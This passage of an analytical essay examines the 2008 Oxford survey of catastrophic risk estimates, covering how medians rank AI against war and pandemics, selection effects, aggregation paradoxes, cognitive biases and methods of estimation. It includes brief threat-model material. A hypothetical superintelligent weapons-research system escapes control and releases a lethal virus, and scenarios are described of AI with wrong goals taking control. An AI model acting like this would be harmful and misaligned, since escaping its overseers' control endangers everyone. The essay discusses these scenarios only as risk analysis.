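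The Oxford meeting covered catastrophes of every kind, so an audience drawn by a general fear of disaster would give high estimates for all the dangers. Suppose that every respondent's estimates were three times as high as those of equally knowledgeable people who did not attend. Dividing the median extinction estimates by three gives 1.7% for AI, 1.3% for wars and 0.7% for engineered pandemics. The overall figure of 19% would be badly inflated, but the ranking would not change.

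The selection of respondents could have changed the ranking only if it favoured AI in particular. AI's median was 1.25 times that of war and 2.5 times that of engineered pandemics, so a modest surplus of people worried about AI could have put it ahead of war, but putting it ahead of pandemics would have taken a much larger one. Such a surplus is possible, since the organisers were themselves interested in superintelligence and the conference attracted notice among transhumanists.

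The Oxford respondents do not look like the Harvard audience, however. Their 5% for AI equals the median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, which asked about disempowerment as well as extinction and set no deadline. The match may be partly luck, since fifteen years and much progress in AI separate the two surveys. Still, half of a large group of AI researchers later gave at least 5%, so the Oxford estimate is hardly extreme.

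Not everyone in this circle expected doom. Brooks reported after the conference that humanity "may never have been safer". Bryan Caplan, an economist who wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, read the whole book and wrote on Econlib that it had not scared him. Only nuclear war gave him pause, and he doubted that AI or nanotechnology threatened his life more than air travel did. Caplan gave no talk at Oxford and may not have attended, but his case shows that people could contribute to the book without being alarmed about AI.

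#### Does it matter that most of them did not work on AI?

The timetable supports the claim that most of the speakers worked on something else. "More than a quarter" is also arithmetically correct, since 5 divided by 19 is 26%. But this divides one median by another, so it may not be the share that any respondent gave to AI. Nanotechnology weapons also had 5%, the same share of the total, so the figure is no more impressive for AI than for a danger that few people now rank so high.

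Outsiders have no professional reason to exaggerate the risk from AI. A virologist, for example, gains nothing if governments spend money on AI safety. A high number from neutral people is therefore better evidence than the same number from campaigners, provided the neutral people can judge the case for themselves. But these outsiders had mostly heard it from one side. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* and gave the only talk on the subject. The LessWrong author wanted an independent check on the Singularity Institute, and a survey of people who had just been listening to its best-known researcher was poorly suited to that. Hanson, whose lack of alarm had puzzled the author, also spoke at Oxford, and his answer, if he gave one, would have been especially useful.

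#### Did they know the most facts?

They probably did about most of the dangers, and many of the facts were reassuring. According to Brooks, Nouri thought bioterrorism was becoming less likely, because automation and centralisation in the biotechnology industry made it harder to produce a dangerous pathogen unnoticed. Cirincione said the threat of nuclear war was at its lowest for 15 years. Morrison said that no asteroid remotely like the one that ended the Cretaceous period was on its way, and Oxford said that governments could now stop an influenza outbreak. Brooks classed only nanotechnology and AI as "unquantifiable".

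AI was one of the two dangers ranked highest for extinction. Specialists in older dangers could point to safeguards and a track record. The case for AI risk was an argument about a machine that nobody had built, and people who found it plausible had no reassuring facts to weigh against it. This difference may partly explain the ranking. The respondents were not necessarily wrong, since a danger without safeguards may well be worse than one that has had decades of attention. But their knowledge is a weak reason to trust their estimate for AI, because there were so few facts to know.

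Better evidence about knowledge and concern comes from AI experts themselves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111. Two thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. AI safety researchers made up 9%, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

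Respondents tended either to see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off or to expect advanced systems to behave like agents with drives of their own. They also rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and respondents in industry 3.6.

Field also tested the experts' familiarity with the ideas behind the worry. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. It is the claim that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in existence. People who knew such concepts were less likely to dismiss the risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors,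 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest.

This fits the LessWrong claim that concern rises with knowledge, but less well than it first appears. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It is also unclear whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek out the arguments, and the safety researchers in the sample had chosen their careers because of that worry. With a 10% response rate, Field could not rule out that people interested in safety were more likely to reply.

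In Field's survey, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine-learning methods than the others did, and more about the theory of AI safety. Those at Oxford in 2008 who had read Yudkowsky's chapter or heard his talk knew some of the theory, but most of them knew little about the engineering. Whether that made them better or worse judges than working AI researchers depends on whether the danger comes from how AI systems are built or from what any sufficiently capable agent would do. Field's two groups disagree about this.

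### Whether the talk on AI moved the answers

The only clue to the survey's timing is a note on the Future of Humanity Institute's conference website that it took place "during the conference", which ran from Thursday evening to Sunday afternoon. The talk on AI began at 10.25 on Sunday, and the meeting closed at 3 pm. If respondents filled in the form when they arrived, they had not yet heard that talk. If they filled it in at the end, they had heard about AI and nanotechnology back to back that morning, and about pandemics and nuclear war the day before.

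Respondents who answered early would have had less prompting to think of AI. Reason reported that on the opening evening Bostrom named nuclear war, engineered plagues and a nanotechnology arms race among the biggest risks. AI is not in that reported list, although the new book on display at the event had a chapter on AI.

The Harvard study gives some idea of what a talk can do. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for 35, and took questions from the audience for another 13. Afterwards the median had moved up one band, to between 60 and 80%. Most people did not budge, but of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The effect depended on how much they already knew:

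| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row amounts to two people out of ten, so Kestin and Soares treat the fall among experts as tentative. The pattern among the rest is clearer, and it casts doubt on the idea that a high estimate from non-specialists carries special weight. Before the event, newcomers and more experienced participants had given similar estimates, and the newcomers' estimates changed most. An astronomer or a virologist hearing about superintelligence for the first time in Oxford would have been in the newcomers' position. Some of the change at Harvard may have been politeness, though, since people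 saw the same questions again just after listening to a speaker. The poll's anonymity would have reduced that pressure but not removed it.

Field's experiment, by contrast, gave too little evidence to conclude that the reading had any effect. Each participant read one of four short passages chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Agreement with statements about risk shifted slightly towards concern, and only 87 of the 111 participants reached the last part of the survey. The participants were machine-learning specialists with views of their own, who spent a few minutes on a text sent by email. The Oxford audience had 50 minutes with a speaker in the room, and for most of them the subject lay outside their own work. In those respects they were closer to the people at Harvard, so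 if the form went round after Sunday's talk, the talk probably raised some of the answers. It is impossible to say by how much. The Harvard average rose by about six percentage points from near 50%, which does not show how far answers of a few per cent would move.

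## What a ranking by median estimate shows

Sandberg and Bostrom asked about three death tolls, and the eight dangers rank differently by median estimate for each. AI ranks seventh at a million deaths, ties for fifth with natural pandemics at a billion, and ties for first with nanotechnology weapons at extinction.

| Danger | Place at a million deaths | Place at a billion deaths | Place at extinction |
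|---|---|---|---|
| Wars of every kind | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Natural pandemics | 2 | 5 (tie) | 7 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3 (tie) | 2 (tie) | 4 |
| Nuclear wars | 3 (tie) | 2 (tie) | 5 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5 | 2 (tie) | 1 (tie) |
| Nuclear terrorism | 6 | 7 (tie) | 8 |
| Superintelligent AI | 7 | 5 (tie) | 1 (tie) |
| Nanotechnology accidents | 8 | 7 (tie) | 6 |

Natural pandemics move in the opposite direction to AI, falling from second place to seventh. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum (2020) argued that estimates must take severity into account, because the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe it has to be. The claim that experts ranked AI first in 2008 is therefore incomplete without a death toll. AI and nuclear weapons changed places in a similar way in the 2022 tournament.

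None of these rankings settles which danger deserves the most attention. If one person held every median estimate, their expected death toll would be at least 529 million for wars, 385 million for nanotechnology weapons and 335 million for AI. These figures use the smallest toll each disaster's threshold allows and a world population of 6.7 billion, roughly that of 2008. War comes first because it has a large chance of killing a billion people and leaving survivors. But some people think extinction is far worse than its death toll suggests. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of extinction research, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), describes one such view, longtermism, which places a high moral value on the lives of people not yet born. A longtermist would care mostly about the extinction column.

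### The all-or-nothing picture of AI

AI is the only danger with the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. For a single person, dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of at least a billion deaths gives a conditional probability:

P(extinction | at least a billion deaths) = P(extinction) / P(at least a billion deaths).

Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for a billion deaths gives the estimated chance that a disaster which has killed a billion people goes on to kill everyone. That chance is 100% for AI, 50% for both nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, 20% for engineered pandemics, 13% for wars, 10% for nuclear wars, 3% for nuclear terrorism and 1% for natural pandemics.

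The order makes sense because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a disease could cause extinction only if it reached nearly everyone on Earth and killed or sterilised an extremely high proportion of them. The machine in Yudkowsky's talk could search for people it had missed, which a virus cannot do. However, the median estimate for AI causing a million deaths is twice the median for a billion, so the risk from AI is not all-or-nothing at the lowest threshold.

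However, the 100% is a ratio of two medians, and no respondent need have believed it except one. Suppose three people answered as follows:

| Respondent | At least a billion deaths from AI | Extinction from AI | Chance that a billion deaths become extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Ben | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Cleo | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 12.5% |

The first two medians match the survey's. Dividing one by the other gives 100%, but the median of the three people's own conditional probabilities is 12.5%. Only Ben holds the all-or-nothing view.

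If an odd number of people answered both questions and none of them contradicted themselves, at least one must have answered as Ben did, with 5% for both. Since both medians are 5%, more than half of them wrote 5% or less for a billion deaths, and more than half wrote 5% or more for extinction. At least one person must be in both majorities, and since that person's figure for extinction can't exceed their figure for a billion deaths, both must be 5%. We can't infer more than that from the medians, and even this person may have thought the true figures were 6% and 4% and written 5% for both.

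### What counts as the source of a disaster

The row for all wars probably overlaps with several others besides the one for nuclear wars. Someone who accepted both median estimates of extinction risk, 4% for all wars and 1% for nuclear wars, would be assigning 3% to wars without nuclear weapons. Rifles and ordinary bombs could hardly kill everyone, so most of that 3% would have to come from armies using engineered viruses, nanotechnology or AI, which all have their own rows. War may therefore rank third largely because its estimate includes risks that are also listed separately.

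Catastrophes also tend to have several causes. Beard and colleagues describe a typical one as a combination of a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage worldwide, and a failure to take adequate precautions. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's example, a world recovering from nuclear war might lack the resources to divert an asteroid. The asteroid would be the immediate cause of extinction, but humanity might have survived if the war had not happened.

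ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. People could use it to fight more destructive wars. It could advance other sciences, such as biology, faster than anyone can govern them. Or people could lose control of a system with superhuman ability to plan.

A single disaster could involve war, superintelligent AI and an engineered pandemic. Suppose two countries are at war, and one has put a superintelligent system in charge of its weapons research. The system escapes control, then designs and releases a virus that kills everyone. The disaster counts as an engineered pandemic if its source is whatever physically killed people, and as an AI disaster if its source is whoever or whatever chose to kill them. If the source is anything without which people would have lived, both count, and the war probably does too.

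The rule used to classify extinctions by cause can reverse a ranking even if no forecast changes. Suppose a respondent assigns a 3% probability to extinction by a virus that an AI system designs and releases, 2% to extinction by AI in some other way, and 2% to extinction by a virus that people design without AI. Classifying by who or what chose to kill gives AI 5% and engineered pandemics 2%, the same as the survey's medians. Classifying by the physical cause of death gives AI 2% and engineered pandemics 5%. If the respondent counts the shared 3% under both risks, the two tie at 5%.

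Later researchers tried to deal with mixed cases through careful wording. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports a questionnaire sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. The questionnaire asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had occurred. The "war" scenario covered a catastrophe that people deliberately caused in a war and that would not have happened without developments in AI. The "misuse" scenario covered other intentional misuse and explicitly excluded anything that belonged under war. These definitions settle many of the mixed cases, though Clarke later acknowledged in a comment that the scenarios overlapped. The Oxford labels had no such definitions, so respondents may have classified mixed cases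 differently from one another.

### Why the parts do not add up to the total

The eight median estimates for extinction add up to 17.58%, or 16.58% if nuclear wars are counted only once. Both sums are lower than the 19% estimate for extinction from any cause, as is the 15.6% obtained by treating the risks as independent.

One person who held all these figures would have to put at least 2.4 percentage points on dangers that were not on the form, such as asteroids. The amount would be larger if the listed dangers overlapped, because then they would cover less of the total between them. But the figures come from a group, and the medians of a group need not add up even when each member's figures do. Suppose that three people consider just two dangers, which cannot both be the cause of extinction:

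| Respondent | Extinction by AI | Extinction by nanotechnology | Extinction by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Ben | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| Cleo | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 21% |
| Mean | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15.3% |

The two medians add up to 4%, but the median total is 21%, even though each row adds up correctly and nobody is worried about a third danger. Anyone who saw only the medians might conclude that the group put 17% on something unlisted. Ann and Ben agree that the total is high but disagree about which danger makes it high, and the median for each danger does not reflect the high estimate from the one who is worried about it.

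The median total can also be smaller than the sum of the medians. If the three people gave AI 5%, 5% and 0%, and nanotechnology 5%, 0% and 5%, both medians would be 5%, but the median total would also be 5%, half the sum of the medians. The difference between 16.58% and 19% may therefore reflect dangers missing from the form, the fact that medians need not add up to the median total, or both, so it is not the group's estimate for missing dangers.

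Clarke and colleagues' survey contains a real example. Three of their scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals taking control of the future. Each had a median between 10% and 12.5%, so the three medians add up to at most 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for the three scenarios, the median total was 50%. Some of the gap may come from blanks, since the researchers asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The rest has the same explanation as the table above. Respondents disagreed strongly about which scenario was likely, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more.

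#### Whether another method would do better

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that averages can have the same problem as medians. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of their other two estimates. The medians are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but the median for total output is 2,900 billion. The averages for output per worker and number of workers multiply to 3,090 billion, but the average for total output is about 3,016 billion.

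Dietrich and List go on to prove that no method can avoid such trouble without giving up something else that people want from a fair method. They set out six conditions. A method should:

- accept any set of opinions, as long as each person's opinions are consistent
- always produce a consistent result
- treat all members of the group equally
- not favour one opinion over another when the group divides between the two
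- settle each question using only the answers to that question
- keep its result when one more person comes round to it

No method can meet all six conditions when a constraint links three or more questions and cannot be reduced to constraints on pairs. The Oxford survey is such a case if every extinction has exactly one source, because the chances for AI, war and the other dangers then cannot add up to more than the chance of extinction from any cause. The median satisfies every condition except the one requiring a consistent result.

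Means would have worked better than medians for the narrower purpose of adding up risks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a paper on tracing materials through an economy, explains why. If two events cannot both happen, averaging the experts' probabilities for each event and adding the results gives the same answer as adding each expert's probabilities first and then averaging the totals. In the table above, the two unrounded means add up to the mean total.

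An average is sensitive to extreme answers. In a group of 13, one person who writes 90% adds almost seven percentage points to the average, and may do so on purpose. Dietrich and List point out that when people answer a single question, nobody can pull the median towards their own view by exaggerating it. They also note that, in an odd-numbered group, the median is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. These are good reasons to prefer the median for a survey at a meeting where some people campaigned against particular dangers. The drawback is that readers cannot add up the medians for different risks.

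ÓhÉigeartaigh says that most of the 19% total came from emerging or future technologies. He is probably right. The medians for nanotechnology weapons, AI, engineered pandemics and nanotechnology accidents add up to 12.5%, about two thirds of 19%. These dangers include the top two in the ranking and the fourth, and much of the 4% for war may involve the same technologies. But the exact share is unknown, because the two thirds is a ratio of medians.

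### Blanks that may have meant zero

Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, and this could have changed the order of the dangers. Suppose that six people put the chance of extinction by AI at 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which gives a median of 5%. If three others left the question blank because they saw no risk, counting them as zeros gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10 and 20, with a median of 2%. The survey's median for engineered pandemics was also 2%, so in a group this small, three such blanks would be enough to remove AI's lead over pandemics.

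Zero is a common answer to questions of this kind. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports on a survey that asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The median answer was 5%, with 25% of respondents answering 0% and 48% answering at least 10%. Leaving out those who answered 0% would have raised the share answering at least 10% to 64% (48 of every 75 remaining respondents) and at least doubled the median, to 10% or more.

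Nobody can make the same correction for the Oxford survey, because the number of blanks is unknown. Omitting blanks that meant zero would inflate the median for any danger, but it would change the order only if such blanks were more common for some dangers than for others. That is quite likely, since sceptics had more reason to skip superintelligence or nanotechnology than war. If so, omitting blanks favoured superintelligence and nanotechnology, the two dangers that came first.

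### How much a small gap can bear

For extinction, the median estimates were 5% for AI, 4% for wars and 2% for engineered pandemics. People seldom answer survey questions to the nearest percentage point. The paper *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) describes how smokers tend to report the number of cigarettes they smoke in multiples of 5, 10 or 20, which can distort the average. The Oxford medians look similarly rounded. Of the 24 medians for the separate dangers, 16 are 5% or higher, and all of those except the 98% for war are multiples of five.

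People have more numbers to choose from below 5%, such as 1, 2 and 3, but someone who wrote 5% could still have meant anything from about 4% to 7%. Nobody may have actually answered 4% for war. With an even number of answers, the median is usually the midpoint of the middle two, so the 4% could be the midpoint of a 3% and a 5%. If so, one more answer of 5% or higher would have produced a three-way tie for first place.

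Much larger surveys have produced bigger gaps in the wrong direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median probability of extinction or disempowerment through AI was 5%, based on 1,321 answers. A separate group estimated the probability of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI systems, and the median of their 661 answers was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, based on 149 and 162 answers.

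In 2022, Grace suggested that the narrower question may have had the higher median because different people answered the two questions and the median fell close to the divide between 5% and 10%. When answers cluster at round numbers, a slight change in the group can move the median from one cluster to the next. This explains the size of the gap, but perhaps not fully why the narrower question had the higher median, because its average in 2023 was also higher, at 19.4% compared with 16.2% for the broader question. With so many respondents, chance would seldom produce a difference that large, so the wording probably mattered too. In either case, a median twice as high did not indicate a greater risk.

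The Oxford survey let the same people answer every question, but it was small and its respondents were not a random sample of any population. If 13 people were a random sample from a larger population, that population's median would lie between their fourth-lowest and tenth-lowest answers about nine times in ten. Among the 1,321 AI researchers, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. If people at Oxford disagreed as widely, the uncertainty around AI's 5% would be roughly 10 to 20 points even with a random sample, far more than the gaps between 5%, 4% and 2%.

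The order of the medians can even be the reverse of what most respondents thought:

| Respondent | AI | Wars | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Ben | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Cleo | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 5% | 4% | 2% |

These medians match the survey's and put AI first, but Ann and Ben both consider AI the smallest of the three dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom could have ruled out such a pattern by reporting how many people gave AI a higher figure than war and how many gave it a higher figure than engineered pandemics. Readers cannot work out these counts because the published dots do not identify individuals.

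AI's one-point lead over war is not evidence that the group worried more about AI, nor does its tie with nanotechnology weapons show that the group worried about both equally. Its lead over engineered pandemics is weak evidence that the group worried more about AI, since a few blank answers, or a different rule for counting a virus made by a machine, could have erased it. The gap between AI, at 5%, and natural pandemics, at 0.05%, is much stronger evidence. Rounding cannot produce a hundredfold difference, and most respondents could have thought natural pandemics the greater danger only if some of them put the chance of extinction by a natural disease above 5%. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural disease could cause human extinction.

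## How reliable a one-off best guess is

Even if the medians summarised the group's beliefs perfectly, those beliefs could be wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" partly because the estimates themselves could be biased. They named unpacking bias, the availability heuristic and "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism", but did not discuss how these might have affected any particular figure.

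### Two biases and the figure for AI

The unpacking effect is the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when it is split into listed parts. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw a diagram with six kinds of cause, such as battery or fuel problems, plus "all other problems", and assigned about 8% of failures to that last category. Another group saw the diagram without three of the six causes. Those three now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but the group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

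Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published a general theory of the effect in 1994. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes at 58% on average. Other students separately estimated the chances for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%.

Superintelligent AI had its own row on the Oxford form, which probably raised its figure, since respondents asked only about extinction in general might not have thought of AI at all. Inflation as large as that for natural causes would turn 4% into 5%. But war and pandemics were also on the form and would have gained in the same way, so the effect is mainly to raise the figures for the eight listed dangers relative to unlisted ones such as asteroids. Among the eight, the form may even have put AI at a disadvantage, because nanotechnology and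 pandemics each had two rows and AI had only one. Separate rows for AI accidents and deliberate misuse would probably have produced a higher combined figure. It isn't possible to confirm any of these effects from the published medians.

People use the availability heuristic when they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by reading out lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and in others the sexes were swapped. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought there were more names of the sex with the famous names. The famous names were easier to remember, so there seemed to be more of them.

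This heuristic could raise or lower estimates of the risk from AI. People can remember wars and epidemics but not a disaster caused by a superintelligent machine, which would lower their estimates. Films and novels would raise them by supplying imaginary examples, and anyone who had just listened to Yudkowsky had a fresh and detailed one. The lack of real examples probably mattered more for the general public in 2008, but the imaginary ones may well have had the stronger effect at this conference, at least on people who answered after the talk.

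The participants could have learned about these biases from another chapter in the book launched at the conference. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reviewed the psychological research. But knowing that a bias exists is not enough to know how far to correct for it.

### When the reasoning may be flawed

Another source of error is a mistake in the calculation itself. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) developed the argument they had presented in Oxford, that a calculated probability must allow for the chance of such a mistake. If a disaster that a report had put at one in a billion did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

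A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical analysis estimating that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher.

"Probing the Improbable" describes three places where an argument can fail. The calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used Imperial units and another expected metric. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The background theory may also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet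 was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was also heating it.

Their main case was the risk from particle accelerators, and two of the physicists whose safety arguments they examined, Arnon Dar and Michelangelo Mangano, also spoke at the Oxford conference. Dar and two colleagues had calculated that an accelerator at Brookhaven, in the United States, had a chance of less than two in a billion per year of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap the experts had missed. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far without allowing for the observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the risk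 even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

The same adjustment matters for the Oxford medians. Take the 0.03% for extinction through nuclear terrorism. Suppose that there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed and that, if so, the risk is 5%. The result is

(0.03% × 0.99) + (5% × 0.01) ≈ 0.08%,

more than two and a half times the original figure. The table makes the same assumptions for four other dangers.

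| Danger | Median for extinction | After allowing for flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 2.03% |
| Nuclear wars | 1% | 1.04% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% | 0.08% |

The bottom of the ranking is less secure than the top, because a small chance of flawed reasoning barely changes an estimate of several per cent but can double an estimate of a few hundredths of a per cent. It can also change the order of the risks. If the chance of flawed reasoning were 2% for nuclear terrorism and 1% for natural pandemics, the estimate for nuclear terrorism would rise to 0.13% and overtake the estimate for natural pandemics.

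However, the top of the ranking is secure only if the chance of error is small, and the case for AI risk had far more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Suppose a respondent meant that the risk was 5% if Yudkowsky's argument was right, but thought there was a 30% chance that it was wrong, in which case the risk was only 0.1%. The overall probability would be about 3.5%, below the 4% for war. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it, but they expect it to raise very low estimates because almost any alternative would be higher.

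A best guess may already allow for error. Someone who thought that Yudkowsky's argument had a 10% chance of being right, and that the risk would be 50% if it was, could have written 5%, a figure that needed no further correction. The estimate for the lowest-ranked risk may also allow for error, but only if the respondent was very confident. Someone who puts that risk at 0.03% overall, but at 5% if their reasoning is flawed, must think there is less than a 0.6% chance that it is flawed.

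Few people have practice estimating probabilities below 1%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommended that forecasters train on such probabilities in simulated worlds before estimating extinction risks. Three of the eight median extinction estimates in the Oxford survey were below 1%, and there is no sign that the respondents had such training.

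### How the survey method compares with others

Beard and colleagues reviewed sources on 13 kinds of hazard and rated each method of estimation on four criteria: how rigorously it uses the limited evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how accessible it is to small research groups, and how useful it is for policy and communication. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. The table gives some of the ratings.

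| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Delphi and similar methods | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

These ratings are informal judgements too, but they come with reasons. A survey can be better than one person's opinion because individual errors may cancel out. That works only if people judge independently, which is doubtful at a conference. Beard and colleagues warn that even an anonymous online survey may not make judgements independent in a close-knit field.

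The loss can be large. If the errors of *n* people have the same spread and every pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. For 13 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. The formula applies to averages, and a median behaves somewhat differently, but it has the same difficulty with shared errors. If everyone in Oxford had been misled by the same talk, extra respondents would not have helped.

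Surveys scored poorly on uncertainty because, in most of them, researchers took little care over who took part, analysed the answers loosely and did not measure how unsure respondents were. Respondents could also have prepared better. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours' training makes most people well calibrated, so that things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Yet few people who had published estimates of existential risk reported any such training.

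Methods that look more objective also have problems. Two groups estimated the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would accidentally cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. A Bayesian network, which maps how one condition makes another more or less likely, can represent complicated causes, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. Prediction markets reward accurate traders, but nobody would be alive to collect on a correct bet that humans will go extinct.

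Beard and colleagues concluded that no method was best for every purpose, but wanted researchers to use Delphi panels and related methods more, particularly for AI. Panellists with extreme estimates have to defend them, which can expose a mistaken assumption before it affects the final figure. The method does not remove bias in the choice of experts, though, and some participants may move towards the group to avoid standing out. Discussion can also drive people towards extremes.

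An exercise by the researcher David Manheim shows how much experts' answers can depend on how they are asked. When he asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. He then challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them consider what properties such a disease would need. They eventually reached a reasonable degree of consensus, and only one still called the event impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be sufficient. In the Oxford survey, an expert with the same initial reaction could have left the question blank or written zero without anyone learning why.

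### Building an estimate from evidence

A survey like Oxford's is close to what *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) calls simple elicitation. The paper compares this method with six other ways to estimate the probability of extinction, several of which require assessors to show how they reached their estimates.

In the whole evidence Bayesian approach, the assessor divides extinction into mutually exclusive threats, then estimates how likely each one is to occur and to prove fatal. In another approach, the assessor imagines one way that humanity could die out, judges how representative it is of all the possible ways, and repeats this until few are left. The assessor then estimates what share of all possible futures ends in extinction. This could reduce the influence of the most vivid scenario, since the assessor must look for others.

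Evidential reasoning goes further by letting people leave part of the probability unassigned. In Tonn and Stiefel's example, evidence about how well humans adapt to environmental change might support a 30% probability that they survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that they do not. The other 60% is uncommitted because the evidence does not settle the matter. Formal rules then combine different pieces of evidence. The Oxford form gave respondents no way to leave probability unassigned, so a 5% from someone who had studied AI for years looks the same as a 5% from someone who had no idea.

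Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods, and proposed showing all the results to a panel of experts, who would then give overall estimates. Beard and colleagues endorsed most of their recommendations but not the panel. They feared that it would blend very different perspectives and lose what was distinctive about each, and that the extra work would discourage researchers from trying at all.

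In his reply, Baum argued that the methods that produce the best results also take the most work. He also separated two questions that a single estimate of existential risk combines: how likely the initial event is, and how likely it is to do enough damage to count as an existential catastrophe if it happens. For nuclear war, the first depends on things like political crises and false alarms, and the second on how well survivors cope. A specialist in one may know little about the other. Respondents to the Oxford survey gave the combined figure, which was quick to do, but their answers don't show which of the two questions they were unsure about.

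Baum also argued that decisions only sometimes require a probability, and that analysts should start from the decision. If a safety measure is cheap and clearly useful, a government does not need to know whether the risk is 1% or 5%. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted a trade-off between rigour and ease, but thought the field could easily do better on both. The Oxford survey supports their view, since asking for a sentence of reasoning beside each number would have taken very little effort.

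### The case for rough numbers

The respondents could still reasonably answer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how to treat warnings of disaster, defends rough estimates using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned NASA before the shuttle's last flight had no large statistical trials to support them, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When people can't avoid a decision, doing nothing is also a choice, so they must use whatever expert judgement they have.

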